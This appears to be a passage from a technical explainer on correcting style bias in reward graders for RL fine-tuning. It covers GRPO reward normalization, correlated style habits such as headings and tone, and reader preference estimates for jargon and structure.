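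With GRPO, the correction strengthens the push toward the family's tone. Before the correction, rewards in a group have a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the scaled bonus for tone is 0.2/0.22, or about 0.9. Afterward, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the scaled bonus is 2. If the answers also differed a lot in quality, the correction would barely change the standard deviation or the push toward tone.

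The effect of a correction also depends on how the habits are correlated. If the policy's plain-prose answers tend to be warmer, removing the bonus for headings will make the warm tone more common. If the policy has learned the whole style from a teacher, its headings and tone probably appear together, and removing the bonus for one could reduce both. In either case, a developer who measured only headings would think the correction had worked, even if the policy now sounded more like the favored family.

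### What a correction can take away

Making a grader indifferent to a style feature often isn't the right goal, because readers have preferences about style. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs, people's dislike of jargon corresponds to a penalty of about 1.3 points under the Bradley-Terry formula, so a grader that was indifferent to jargon would still overrate answers that use it. Making a grader indifferent to structure would overcorrect, because people's preference for structured answers corresponds to a bonus of about 2 points.

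The right bonus also depends on the prompt. A strong model may put the answer first, number the steps of a procedure and say when it is unsure. A correction that penalizes all text typical of that model will discourage these useful habits along with the empty ones, and perhaps accurate answers too. It is safer to base the correction on which style readers prefer when they compare the same content in both styles, measured separately for each kind of prompt.
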